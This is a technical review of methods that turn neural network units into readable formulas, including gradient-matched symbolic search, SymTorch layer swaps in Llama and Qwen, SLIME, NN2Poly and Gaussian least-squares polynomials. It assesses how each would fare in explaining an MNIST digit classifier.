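In five of the twelve experiments, the inputs describe moving particles. The anchor and the second input are two moments on the same trajectory, and the third comes from a different one. In four of these experiments, energy stays constant along each trajectory, so a network can solve the task by computing the energy. For a particle with energy ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴, where x is its position and v its velocity, the search returned v² + x² + 0.513x⁴. This is twice the energy, apart from a small error in the last coefficient. In the fifth experiment, the search found angular momentum in the same way. The other seven experiments concern quantities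 that stay the same when a matrix or a point in spacetime is described in different coordinates, such as the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries).

Patel and Wetzel report a correct formula in all twelve cases, which have two to sixteen inputs. The sixteen-input case is the trace of a 4 × 4 matrix, which is just the sum of four of the inputs. Ignoring φ helps when the unit's values vary nonlinearly with the known quantity, as they do in most of the other cases.

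The experiment on antisymmetric 3 × 3 matrices, whose entries satisfy A₂₁ = −A₁₂ and so on, is a particularly good test of matching gradients. The textbook formula for the constant quantity is A₁₂² + A₂₃² + A₁₃². The search returned A₁₂A₂₁ + A₂₃A₃₂ + A₁₃A₃₁, which has the same values on such matrices apart from the sign. A fit to values could not have distinguished the two formulas, but their gradients differ because the first uses three entries and the second uses six. The network's training data also included matrices that are not antisymmetric, and for those only the second formula is partly correct. It lacks the products of diagonal entries that appear in the general formula. The search could not find these products because it evaluated gradients only at antisymmetric matrices, where the diagonal is zero and the gradients of the products vanish.

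The twelve successes out of twelve depended partly on knowing the answers. For each experiment, Patel and Wetzel chose the formula on the Pareto front that most closely matched the known answer. They note that this formula was often where the loss dropped most steeply, so a user without the answer would often, but not always, have found it too. In some cases the network had at first learned a polynomial approximation of the expected quantity, and they widened the range of the data until the expected formula appeared. That is reasonable for discovering physical laws, but if the goal is to interpret a network, the polynomial may have been the correct description of the network trained on the original data.

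The method also interprets one unit at a time. Wetzel recommends it for narrow layers whose units encode separate quantities, because it cannot recover information spread over several units.

### What would go wrong with digit images

A classifier for handwritten digits differs from these networks in several important ways, starting with the number of inputs. A formula that uses eight pixels has a gradient of zero for the other 776. If a unit's gradient is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, the cosine between the two gradients can't exceed √(8/784), or about 0.10, and the loss can't fall below 1.8. A formula with an unrelated gradient has a loss of about 2. The formula would need 635 pixels to reach a cosine of 0.9. Real gradients are less even, but Rowland's polynomial could have a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the network's output and still have a high loss.

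A polynomial fitted to a unit's values can use one pixel in place of its neighbours. Fitting to gradients prevents this because the polynomial must match the network's response to each pixel separately. Gradient matching is therefore more faithful, but a faithful formula may have to be too long to read.

Many of those separate responses are also left over from the network's random initial weights. According to *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST images, and 153 account for 95%. The images hardly vary in the remaining 631 directions, so training has little influence on how the network responds to changes in those directions. If a pixel is always blank, its weights receive no training signal and keep their random initial values unless a penalty shrinks them. *Explaining high-dimensional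 text classifiers* (2023) summarises a theoretical result that, for simplified data lying exactly in a flat subspace, the part of the gradient pointing out of the subspace is large and barely changes from its initial value. If a search matched the whole gradient, much of what it fitted would be random values left over from initialisation.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows how arbitrary the gradient can be in these directions. For data on a flat surface, one can alter a classifier so that its gradient at right angles to the surface takes any chosen value, without changing its training or test error. The alteration would change a formula fitted to gradients but not one fitted to values. The gradient fit is correct in the sense that the two classifiers respond differently to unusual inputs, but most readers want to know how the network handles digits.

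A possible remedy is to discard the part of each gradient that points away from the data before comparing directions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses a similar projection during training to penalise models whose gradients leave the region of natural images. For MNIST, one could keep only each gradient's components along the 153 main directions. The search would then lose some of its advantage in experiment 7, since two features that are equal on all the data differ only in the discarded directions.

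ReLU units cause a different difficulty because the gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region and jumps at the border, while a polynomial's gradient changes smoothly. The quadratic given earlier fits a single ReLU with an R² of 0.99, but its slope fits the ReLU's slope of 0 or 1 with an R² of only 0.70. A polynomial can therefore follow a ReLU unit's values closely and still have the wrong gradient in many places. Wetzel reports numerical artefacts near the kinks and advises using ELU units, and Udrescu and colleagues likewise call for smooth activation functions in one of their derivative tests. Changing the activation function doesn't help explain an existing ReLU classifier, however. A hidden ReLU unit's gradient is also zero on images that leave it inactive, although one can use the gradient of its pre-activation instead.

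Even smooth networks can have rough gradients. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) use gradient alignment to find physical laws and report that the derivatives of standard networks are generally too inaccurate for this. They switched to a special type of network whose first derivatives are about 1,400 times as accurate as those of ordinary networks after common training, and recovered all 120 equations of a standard benchmark from noise-free data. They measure inaccuracy against the true law. In interpretation, the rough gradient is part of what the network computes, but a short formula still can't reproduce it.

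Digit images probably form several separate clusters, so the proof's guarantee does not hold across them. A formula could have the right gradient on every 4 and every 9 and still need a different φ for each digit. The rule for dropping points could also remove many images, since a well-trained classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one digit for most images.

Using blocks of pixels as inputs instead of single pixels would ease some of these problems. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels would give 49 inputs, and the gradient for each block would be the sum of its pixels' gradients. Random responses would partly cancel in the sum, and neighbouring pixels could again substitute for one another. The resulting formula would describe areas of the image, which is the safer level at which to interpret it, as argued for Rowland's polynomial. But 49 inputs are still three times as many as in the largest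 published test, and the formula would miss any dependence on detail within a block.

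## Swapping formulas into working networks: SymTorch

If a formula captures what one part of a network does, the network should still work when the formula replaces that part. *SymTorch*, by Elizabeth Tan, Adil Soubki and Miles Cranmer, presents a software package that makes such swaps in networks written with PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The package finds the formulas using PySR, which Cranmer also developed. The approach goes back to an experiment in physics.

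### Force laws from graph networks

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained graph networks to predict how interacting particles accelerate, then looked for the force law inside the networks. In a graph network, a small network called the message function takes two particles at a time and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up all the messages for a particle, and a second small network, the node function, computes the particle's acceleration from that sum and the particle's own properties. Newtonian physics has the same structure, since a particle's acceleration is the sum of the pairwise forces on it divided by its mass.

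This structure makes the search feasible. Suppose the true law has the form f(g(pair 1) + g(pair 2) + …), and that finding either f or g alone means trying a billion formulas. A search on the raw data has to find both at once, which means 10¹⁸ combinations. A trained graph network supplies the values of g separately, so a program can fit g and f one at a time and try only two billion formulas. The message function also takes only two particles as input, however many the system contains. When Cranmer and colleagues ran a search program on the raw data for six particles, it returned a meaningless formula that fit poorly. The patch-by-patch network that PySR's developer recommended for MNIST has a similar structure.

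A message doesn't have to equal the force, but there is a reason to expect a simple relation. Forces add up, so if the network is right for any number of particles, applying the node function to a sum of messages must give the same result as applying it to each message and adding the results. The node function is therefore linear in the messages. If a message has as many numbers as the force has dimensions, the relation can be inverted, and each number in the message is a weighted sum of the force's components. For a spring in two dimensions, the search returned

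0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along each axis and r is the total distance. This is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is the spring force measured along a slanted direction.

The length of the messages turned out to be decisive. Cranmer and colleagues tested four force laws in two and three dimensions, with four ways of training the network:

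| Messages | Force laws recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 100 numbers, unrestricted | 0 |
| 2 or 3 numbers, matching the dimensions | 8 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their absolute values | 6 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty for deviating from random noise | 4 |

The unrestricted networks predicted just as well. For the two-dimensional spring, the average error was 0.047 for the unrestricted network and 0.046 for the one with two-number messages. But the true force accounted for only 3% of the variance in the unrestricted network's most important message numbers, compared with practically all of it in the other network's. So two networks can predict equally well even though only one contains a part with a readable formula. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to explain an existing classifier, since its designers probably didn't train it to be readable.

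The method also worked on a problem with no known answer, predicting how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter. Its formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. Cranmer and colleagues also ran a test that left the densest fifth of the clumps out of training. On those clumps, the network's error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089. The formula is probably closer to the real relationship than the network is, but it poorly describes how the network behaves on dense clumps.

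### Recording, fitting and replacing

A SymTorch user chooses a module of a trained network and runs data through the network while the package records the module's inputs and outputs. PySR then evolves a separate formula for each output. The user picks one formula from each output's Pareto front, or accepts PySR's choice, and SymTorch replaces the module with the chosen formulas. The rest of the network can then be trained further while the formulas stay fixed. Fitting each output separately avoids SRNet's restriction to one shared function per layer, but a layer of 100 units requires 100 searches.

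Tan and colleagues repeated the force-law experiment in two dimensions with a new training method that removes the least variable message numbers until two remain. The formulas for both numbers had the correct form under all four laws, apart from small flaws such as an extra constant. The search took about ten minutes on a laptop. For two of the laws, the formulas lacked the mass of the particle receiving the message. Tan and colleagues explain that a message can carry an acceleration instead of a force, because the network predicts equally well whether it divides by mass before or after summing the messages. The formula for a module therefore depends on which calculations that particular network does in that module.

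Another experiment used the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions, in which small initial differences soon become large. Tan and colleagues simulated one trajectory and turned it into a larger set of measurements with a random linear map. Their network compresses the measurements with a linear layer, predicts the rates of change with a small nonlinear network, and converts the result back. SymTorch replaced the nonlinear part with formulas. These trace out the same two-lobed shape as the Lorenz equations, though they look different because the network learned its own coordinates.

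The original network predicted its training trajectory better than the formulas did. But over 200 trajectories with new starting points, the formulas had a much lower average error, whether or not the linear layers were retrained. Tan and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted its single trajectory. As with dark matter, the formulas improved on the network by leaving out some of what it had learned, but explaining why the network fails on new trajectories would require the part they left out.

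Whether a search finds a simple formula also depends on what the network has learned. Tan and colleagues trained two networks on ten temperature values from a solution of the heat equation, and penalised one for violating that equation. From the penalised network, they recovered e^(−1.981t) sin(3.144x); the true constants are 1.974 and π. The other network's mean squared error was about a thousand times as high, and the search did not find the correct form from it.

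### A language model's arithmetic

SymTorch can also treat a whole model as a single function. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in strings of six binary digits. They extracted the numbers from its answers and searched for a formula for each task. The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but PySR did not select it for any of them. For multiplication it chose

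x₀x₁ + x₁ / (1.66 − 31.3 sin(x₀)).

The first term is the correct product. The second is usually well under 1% of the product, but it becomes large for the few values of x₀ that bring the denominator close to zero.

Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. This is doubtful, at least for multiplication. The sine changes sign about every three whole numbers, and there is no obvious reason for the model's mistakes to follow that pattern. The term more likely fits a few wrong answers. Under PySR's default selection rule, a longer formula that fits a few large errors can rule out the correct one. Testing the selected formula on new pairs of numbers would show whether the errors are systematic. The whole Pareto front is worth reading, because a reader who looked only at the selected formula could easily miss that the model mostly multiplies correctly.

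### Replacing layers of a language model

The most ambitious swap involved Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba. Its 28 MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary units, alternate with attention layers, which pass information between words. Each MLP layer takes in 1,536 numbers, computes 8,960 hidden values, and outputs 1,536 numbers. Evolving 1,536 formulas with 1,536 inputs each would be infeasible, so Tan and colleagues first reduced the inputs and outputs to a few principal components.

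The replacement for a layer works in three steps:

1. Compute 32 principal components from the 1,536 inputs.
2. Evaluate eight evolved formulas, each of which can use any of the 32 components.
3. Treat the eight results as principal components of the output, and convert them back into 1,536 numbers.

PySR fitted the formulas to 6,000 samples recorded while the model processed Wikipedia text. In one version of the experiment, fitting the formulas for three layers took seven to eight hours on a laptop, or about 20 minutes per formula.

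Tan and colleagues measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely options. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.79. For comparison, they also removed the layers altogether, and they ran a version that compresses the inputs and outputs but keeps the original layer in between. The table shows the rise in perplexity:

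| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 1.004 | 1.289 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

For up to three layers, compression alone lowers quality as much as compression followed by formulas. Tan and colleagues conclude that the dimension reduction, not the formulas, limits quality. Replacing layers with formulas also works better than removing them, which they take as evidence that the formulas capture what the layers do.

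Both conclusions need qualifying. Removing the first layer does only 0.565 of damage, because Tan and colleagues started with the layers whose replacement did the least damage. Compression alone does 0.451, or 80% as much, so it destroys most of the layer's contribution before any formula is involved. The formulas only had to reproduce the remaining fifth, and their success at this falls far short of showing that eight short formulas can do the work of an MLP layer.

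In the model's second layer, compression alone raised the perplexity by 4.8, while the formulas raised it by 1,982, possibly because the search could use reciprocals and exponentials, which produce enormous values on unusual inputs. With four or more layers replaced, however, the formulas raised it less than compression alone did, so their outputs can't closely match those of the compressed layers.

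The swap was also meant to make the model faster. Replacing four layers increased its speed by 9.8%, while removing the same layers increased it by 10.3%. In the published figures, no similar-sized model in the comparison was both faster and more accurate than the versions with one to four replaced layers. *SymTorch* extends this claim to seven layers, but with five replaced, Qwen has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B (14.21) and processes about 5,300 tokens per second, compared with Llama's 6,050.

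### Principal components of pixels

The same reduction would make a search over digit images far easier. With 32 principal components as inputs, a polynomial of degree 2 has 561 possible terms, instead of 308,505 with all the pixels. A polynomial of degree 5 has about 436,000, instead of 2.5 trillion. Each component is a weighted sum of pixels, so a polynomial in the components is still a polynomial in the pixels, and its degree is no higher.

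However, it is much harder to read. A component can depend on all 784 pixels, so a single product of two components can expand into 307,720 terms in pixels. The reader could no longer see from the formula that only a few pixels matter. *From Embeddings to Equations* (2025) makes a similar trade-off, evolving formulas over the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. People can interpret those numbers only with further analysis.

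Images have an advantage here because a component's weights can be displayed as a picture. A reader could interpret a term as how well an image matches two patterns at once. That works for a formula with two or three components, but probably not for one with twenty, because the patterns overlap and have both positive and negative weights.

Principal components can also discard the details that most affect a unit's output, because they are chosen only by how much the images vary. The short stroke that closes the top of a 4 and makes it look like a 9 may account for little of the variance in MNIST, yet a "9" unit could depend on it. Tan and colleagues suggest learning the weighted sums instead, which would help with this problem but not make the formulas easier to read. The blocks of pixels considered earlier also lose fine detail, but each block has a clear place in the image.

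### SLIME: a formula for one neighbourhood

A formula can be simpler if it only has to describe a network near one input. SymTorch includes a method for fitting such formulas called SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025. SLIME takes the chosen input's nearest neighbours in the data, adds random points around the input, and records the network's output for all of them. PySR then fits a formula by weighted least squares, giving less weight to random points further from the input. LIME and GPX, described earlier, don't use the real neighbours.

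SymTorch's *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)* gives an example with a network that separates two interlocking spirals. Near the chosen point, the rule "class 1 if x₀ is above 5.84" has an error of practically zero. PySR instead selected a longer formula containing a cosine because its error was exactly zero, which made its score infinite, but the short rule is almost certainly the better explanation.

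Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight tabular data sets, using five inputs from each and testing both methods on 500 new points around every input. On the six classification data sets, SLIME's formulas gave the same class as the network on at least 95% of the new points for 28 of the 30 inputs, compared with 18 for LIME. But for one person in a data set on incomes, SLIME had a worse cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, at 15.94 against 1.17 for LIME.

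The other two data sets involve predicting house prices and concrete strength. SLIME had a higher R² than LIME for all ten inputs, but its R² was negative for four of them. One of those four formulas, 1.43 × income / household size − 0.36 × rooms, is short and sounds sensible but describes the network poorly.

LIME's R² was negative for nine of the ten inputs and as low as −74. A weighted sum fitted to points from the area used for testing would rarely do much worse than a constant, so LIME's default settings probably sample from a much wider area. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether nonlinear formulas are better than weighted sums. Fitting both to the same points would be a fairer test.

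For a digit classifier with ReLU units, the formula needed would depend heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. Very close to an image, a weighted sum of pixels is usually enough, because the network is linear within each region. Products of pixels become useful only when the neighbourhood covers several regions and the formula has to approximate the kinks between them.

### When distillation fails

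Tan and colleagues give several reasons why a search may fail to produce a useful formula. Its running time grows steeply with the number of inputs, and every output needs its own search. Some modules are too complicated for any short formula to be accurate. The search can use only the operations that the user allows, so it may miss a compact formula that needs another operation. PySR's measure of complexity is also a poor guide to readability, since by default sin(sin(x)) counts as no more complex than x + 2. Formulas that replace several layers are fitted separately, so their errors can combine in unexpected ways.

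A network can also spread one function over several entangled parts, so that none of them has a short formula. This is the most plausible reason for the failures with unrestricted messages in the force-law experiment, and Cranmer and colleagues also link failed searches to networks that did not learn a compact representation. In a digit classifier, for example, 15 hidden units could jointly detect loops. Each unit's formula would then mix part of the loop detection with other things, while some weighted sum of the units might have a simple formula. SymTorch could search for a formula for that sum, but someone would first have to find the right weights.

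## Computing the polynomial from the weights: NN2Poly

A network's weights and biases determine every unit completely, so one can also calculate an approximating polynomial directly from them, without a search and without running any images through the network. The only obstacle is the activation function, because a network otherwise just multiplies and adds. A Taylor series gets around this by replacing a function with a polynomial that has the same value, slope and higher derivatives at one chosen point. For tanh, an S-shaped activation function with values between −1 and 1, the series around zero begins

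tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − 17z⁷/315 + …

*Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) derives the polynomial's coefficients for networks with one hidden layer. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to any number of hidden layers, as long as each unit takes in all the values of the previous layer.

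### One tanh unit by hand

Suppose a unit with two inputs computes tanh(z), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, b = 0.2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.3. To expand it to third order, we replace tanh(z) with z − z³/3 and multiply out the cube. The term bw₁w₂x₁x₂ appears six times in z³, once for each ordering of b, w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, so the coefficient of x₁x₂ is −6bw₁w₂/3 = −2bw₁w₂, or −0.06.

| Term | Coefficient in terms of the weights | Value |
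|---|---|---|
| constant | b − b³/3 | 0.197 |
| x₁ | w₁ − b²w₁ | 0.480 |
| x₂ | w₂ − b²w₂ | 0.288 |
| x₁² | −bw₁² | −0.050 |
| x₁x₂ | −2bw₁w₂ | −0.060 |
| x₂² | −bw₂² | −0.018 |
| x₁³ | −w₁³/3 | −0.042 |
| x₁²x₂ | −w₁²w₂ | −0.075 |
| x₁x₂² | −w₁w₂² | −0.045 |
| x₂³ | −w₂³/3 | −0.009 |

The polynomial has ten coefficients, computed from two weights and a bias. The joint terms are negative because tanh levels off, so x₂ adds less once x₁ has raised the pre-activation. Without a bias, the coefficient of x₁x₂ would be zero, but the inputs would still interact through the terms of degree three.

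If both pixels are white (0), the pre-activation is 0.2, and if both are black (1), it is 1. Tripling the bias and both weights raises the second figure to 3. The table shows how well the series does at these three values:

| Pre-activation | tanh | Third order | Seventh order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.667 | 0.746 |
| 3 | 0.995 | −6 | −91.6 |

At a pre-activation of 3, the extra terms make the approximation much worse. The series for tanh converges only for pre-activations between −π/2 and π/2 (about ±1.57). For the sigmoid and for softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, the range is −π to π. This fits Morala and colleagues' simulations of networks with one hidden layer, where softplus gave the most accurate polynomials and tanh the least accurate. Raising the order from three to seven lowered the average error slightly but made the results much more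 variable.

The ReLU has no Taylor series at zero because it has a kink there, so NN2Poly cannot handle the many image classifiers that use it.

### Degree and depth

In a deeper network, each second-layer unit takes a weighted sum of the first layer's polynomials, which is also a polynomial in the inputs. NN2Poly then applies the series for the activation function to that polynomial, and repeats both steps for each layer up to the output. This gives every unit its own polynomial, but the degree multiplies at each layer. With third-order series, the degree is 3 after one hidden layer, 9 after two and 81 after four. Even with two inputs, a polynomial of degree 81 has up to 3,403 terms.

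Morala and colleagues therefore set a maximum degree, usually two or three, and drop all higher-degree terms at every layer. They argue that if a network is trained on data with a simple structure, the coefficients of those terms should be close to zero anyway. Dropping them early doesn't distort the remaining terms, because multiplying polynomials never turns a high-degree term into a lower-degree one.

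If the series for each activation function converges and has enough terms, the result is close to the Taylor polynomial of the whole network at the input where every variable is zero. Its degree-one coefficients are then close to the unit's gradient at that input. In the example above, the coefficient of x₁ is 0.480, and the unit's exact slope along x₁ at that input is 0.4805. So the polynomial is most reliable near this input, which may be far from any real data.

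### Constraining the weights

To keep pre-activations within range, Morala and colleagues require the absolute values of each hidden unit's weights and bias to add up to 1 during training. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1, so do the pre-activations. The outputs of tanh also lie in this range, so the same bound holds in the next hidden layer. The output layer needs no constraint if it has no activation function.

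The constraint slows learning. In an example in *nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024), which describes the method's software package, a network with five inputs hardly improved during roughly the first 200 of 900 passes through the training data. The constraint can also prevent learning. In simulations with one to seven hidden layers, polynomials for constrained sigmoid and softplus networks had lower errors than those for tanh networks, but these low errors are of little use because only the tanh networks learned the data satisfactorily.

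Another drawback is that constrained networks are closer to linear, since tanh bends only moderately between −1 and 1. In an example with three hidden layers, Morala and colleagues found that the constrained network's pre-activations quickly narrowed to a small range around zero in the deeper layers, where tanh is almost straight. The constraint therefore simplifies the network as well as making it easier to approximate.

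Without the constraint, the polynomial's accuracy depends on the weights that training happens to produce. For networks with one hidden layer, Morala and colleagues show one unconstrained example where the polynomial reproduces the network almost perfectly and another where it fails because many pre-activations are too large. They note that results can differ even between networks trained on the same data. In the example with three hidden layers, the polynomial for the unconstrained network was clearly inaccurate, and the network's pre-activations spread further with each layer. NN2Poly can be run on an existing tanh or sigmoid classifier, but someone has to check the pre-activations before trusting the result. If they are too large, the classifier can be retrained with the constraint, but the polynomial then approximates the retrained network instead of the original.

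### Regression results

Most of the simulations use data generated from polynomials, which favours the method. In one test, Morala and colleagues generated 500 data points from 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise and trained ten constrained networks on them, each with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units. On average, the two largest coefficients in the resulting polynomials were those of x₂x₃ and x₁, the two terms in the original polynomial.

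The software paper has a similar example with the function 2 − 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃ + 3x₄. The polynomial has a large coefficient for x₂x₃, as it should, but it also has noticeable third-degree terms, such as x₂x₃x₄, that are not in the function. Morala and colleagues attribute these to spurious relationships that the network learned, in which case the polynomial should include them, because it approximates the network.

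Morala and colleagues tested the method on real data using the Boston Housing data set, which has 506 rows and 13 inputs for predicting house prices. They again trained ten constrained networks and limited the polynomials to degree three, which allows 560 terms. A plot for one network shows that the polynomial closely matches it, but they give no numerical error. The largest coefficients have plausible signs: prices rise with the number of rooms and fall with the crime rate and the share of lower-status residents.

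### Classification results

For classification, NN2Poly produces one polynomial per class that approximates the class's output before the softmax. In a small example with three penguin species and four body measurements, the polynomials predicted the same species as a constrained network for all 83 test penguins.

The larger test uses Covertype, a data set of 581,012 plots of forest land in Colorado with 54 inputs and seven forest types. The network had three hidden layers of 100 tanh units and classified 71.7% of the test plots correctly. The last column of the table gives the mean squared error for cottonwood/willow, the forest type with the largest errors.

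| Maximum degree | Terms per forest type | Same class as the network | Largest mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 99.3% | 0.043 |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.3% | 0.041 |
| 3 | 29,260 | 95.3% | 0.419 |

The 99.3% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a polynomial of degree one is just a weighted sum of the inputs. The polynomial's accuracy must be within one percentage point of the network's, so the network did little that a linear classifier could not do. In *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2021), ordinary multilayer networks classified over 96% of Covertype plots correctly, although on a different split of the data. Approximating a network that accurate would be a much harder test. Morala and colleagues do not state whether they constrained their Covertype network, but a constraint could explain both its low accuracy and its near-linearity.

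It is also odd that degree three does worse. Morala and colleagues explain that higher-order approximations lose accuracy faster outside the valid range, but a constrained network's pre-activations should not leave that range. A software error may have contributed. According to the package's changelog on R-universe, a version released in July 2026 fixed a long-standing bug that had produced wrong results for some high-order terms. The changelog has no reference to the Covertype results, so only a rerun could show whether the bug affected them.

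Morala and colleagues also use the coefficients to diagnose the network. The network never predicts aspen, and the aspen polynomial has a negative coefficient for elevation, even though aspen typically grows on high plains and mountains. They conclude that the network has not learned this forest type properly. The network does fail on aspen, but the sign alone is weak evidence of that, because softmax depends only on differences between the classes' scores. Adding the same multiple of elevation to all seven polynomials could change the sign without changing any prediction. Comparing the elevation coefficients of different forest types avoids this problem.

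### The R package

The method is available as a free R package, nn2poly. According to the manual for version 1.0.1, *Neural Network Weights Transformation into Polynomial Coefficients* (Morala and Ucar, 2026), the package supports tanh, sigmoid, softplus and linear layers. By default, it expands each activation function to order eight and limits the polynomial to degree two. It accepts networks from two common deep learning libraries, or a plain list of weight matrices. Users can also get the polynomials for all hidden units, and plot each layer's pre-activations against the Taylor approximation to check whether they stay where the approximation is accurate.

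The July 2026 release also introduced a faster algorithm. The development version can also expand around a value other than zero, which could help with units whose pre-activations cluster away from zero, but not with those whose pre-activations are widely spread.

### What 784 pixels would require

Neither the papers nor the manual reports a test on images. Morala and colleagues leave images to future work, because each pixel would be a separate variable and the number of terms grows too quickly. For 784 pixels, their formula gives 308,505 terms up to degree two and about 81 million up to degree three. Because NN2Poly needs a polynomial for every hidden unit, a layer of 100 units would have about 31 million coefficients at degree two, or roughly 250 megabytes. At degree three it would have 8.1 billion, or about 65 gigabytes. Storing the degree-two polynomials therefore looks feasible on an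 ordinary computer, but nobody could read them without discarding nearly all of their terms.

The weight constraint would be a bigger problem. Programmers commonly initialise a unit with 784 inputs using random weights with a standard deviation of 1/28. The absolute values of these weights add up to about 22, so the constraint would shrink them to less than a twentieth of their size. With 100 black pixels on a white background of zeros, the pre-activation would then typically be around 0.016, where tanh differs from a straight line by less than one part in ten thousand. Training could make the unit less linear by concentrating its weights on a few pixels, but the network would be quite unlike an ordinary digit classifier.

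The package also offers a looser constraint, which limits the sum of the squared weights to 1. With 784 inputs between −1 and 1, this allows pre-activations of up to 28, far outside the range where the series works.

The centre of the expansion, where every variable is zero, is also unsuitable for digits. It is a blank image if the pixels run from 0 to 1, and a uniform mid-grey one if they run from −1 to 1.

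### Compared with an evolved polynomial

NN2Poly's main advantage over an evolutionary search is that it calculates the coefficients from the network's weights. In the earlier example of two identical neighbouring pixels, NN2Poly gives every term containing the unused pixel a coefficient of zero, whereas a search could use either pixel. NN2Poly also makes no random choices, so repeating the calculation gives the same polynomial. But like a formula fitted to gradients, the polynomial includes any random weights left over from initialisation.

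An evolved polynomial can be far shorter, and it can be accurate where the Taylor series fails. Consider again the two-pixel unit with its weights and bias tripled. If the pixels are always pure black or white, the polynomial

0.537 + 0.433x₁ + 0.368x₂ − 0.344x₁x₂

matches the unit on all four possible inputs, apart from rounding. NN2Poly's third-order polynomial has ten terms and gives −6 instead of 0.995 when both pixels are black. The shorter formula works because its coefficients are chosen to fit the unit's actual values, not its derivatives at one point. Belrose and Rigg combine the two approaches by calculating least-squares polynomials from the weights for an assumed distribution of inputs.

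## Best-fitting linear and quadratic polynomials for an MNIST network

Belrose and Rigg calculate least-squares polynomials from a network's weights, assuming that the network has one hidden layer and that its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many variables). They apply the method to an MNIST classifier with ReLU units, so their study is the closest test so far of whether polynomials in the pixels can explain a digit network.

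### The linear case

Let f be the value to approximate and x the list of pixels. The best formula of the form β·x + α has

β = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f) and α = E[f] − β·E[x],

where E stands for an average over the inputs. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Cov(x) is the table of covariances between all pairs of pixels, and Cov(x, f) lists the covariance of each pixel with f. The assumed distribution supplies E[x] and Cov(x). The other two averages involve the network and run over a space of 784 dimensions, where one can usually only estimate them by sampling.

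Gaussian inputs remove this difficulty. Consider a hidden unit φ(z), with pre-activation z = w·x + b. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian too, so z follows a bell curve whose mean m and standard deviation s come directly from the weights, the bias and the pixel statistics. The average of φ(z) is therefore a one-dimensional integral. For a ReLU it is

E[ReLU(z)] = m·Φ(m/s) + s·p(m/s),

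where p is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of the given point. Φ(m/s) is also the share of inputs on which the unit is active.

For the covariances, Belrose and Rigg use Stein's lemma:

Cov(xⱼ, φ(z)) = Cov(xⱼ, z) · E[φ′(z)].

This holds because the pixel xⱼ can be split into a multiple of z and a remainder. With Gaussian variables the remainder is independent of z, so it adds nothing to the covariance with φ(z). That leaves the covariance of z with φ(z), which integration by parts shows is s² times the average slope of φ, again a one-dimensional integral.

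Substituting this into the formula for β gives β = E[φ′(z)]·w, because Cov(x, z) equals Cov(x) times w and Cov(x) cancels. The best linear formula for a hidden unit therefore has the unit's own weights, multiplied by its average slope. For a ReLU, the average slope is the share of inputs on which the unit is active. The pre-activation of an output unit is a weighted sum of hidden units, so its best linear formula is the same weighted sum of their best linear formulas. The result holds despite the ReLU's kink, because the average slope exists even though a Taylor series at the kink does not.

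If the inputs to the earlier two-pixel unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), are independent Gaussian pixels with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the pre-activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71. The unit is active half the time, so both coefficients are 0.5. Its average value is 0.71 × 0.399, or 0.28, which makes the constant 0.28 − 0.5 = −0.22. The resulting formula, −0.22 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, is almost the same as the best linear formula for pure black and white pixels, whose constant was −0.25.

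How well such a formula fits depends only on how often the unit is active:

| Share of inputs on which the ReLU is active | R² of the best linear formula | R² of the best quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 84% | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The middle row follows from a series in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), whose constant, linear and quadratic coefficients are 1/(2π), 1/4 and 1/(4π). When the ReLU's input follows a standard normal distribution, these are the contributions of each part to the average of its squared output, which is 1/2. Subtracting the constant part leaves a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. The linear part accounts for 0.25 of that and the quadratic part for another 0.08.

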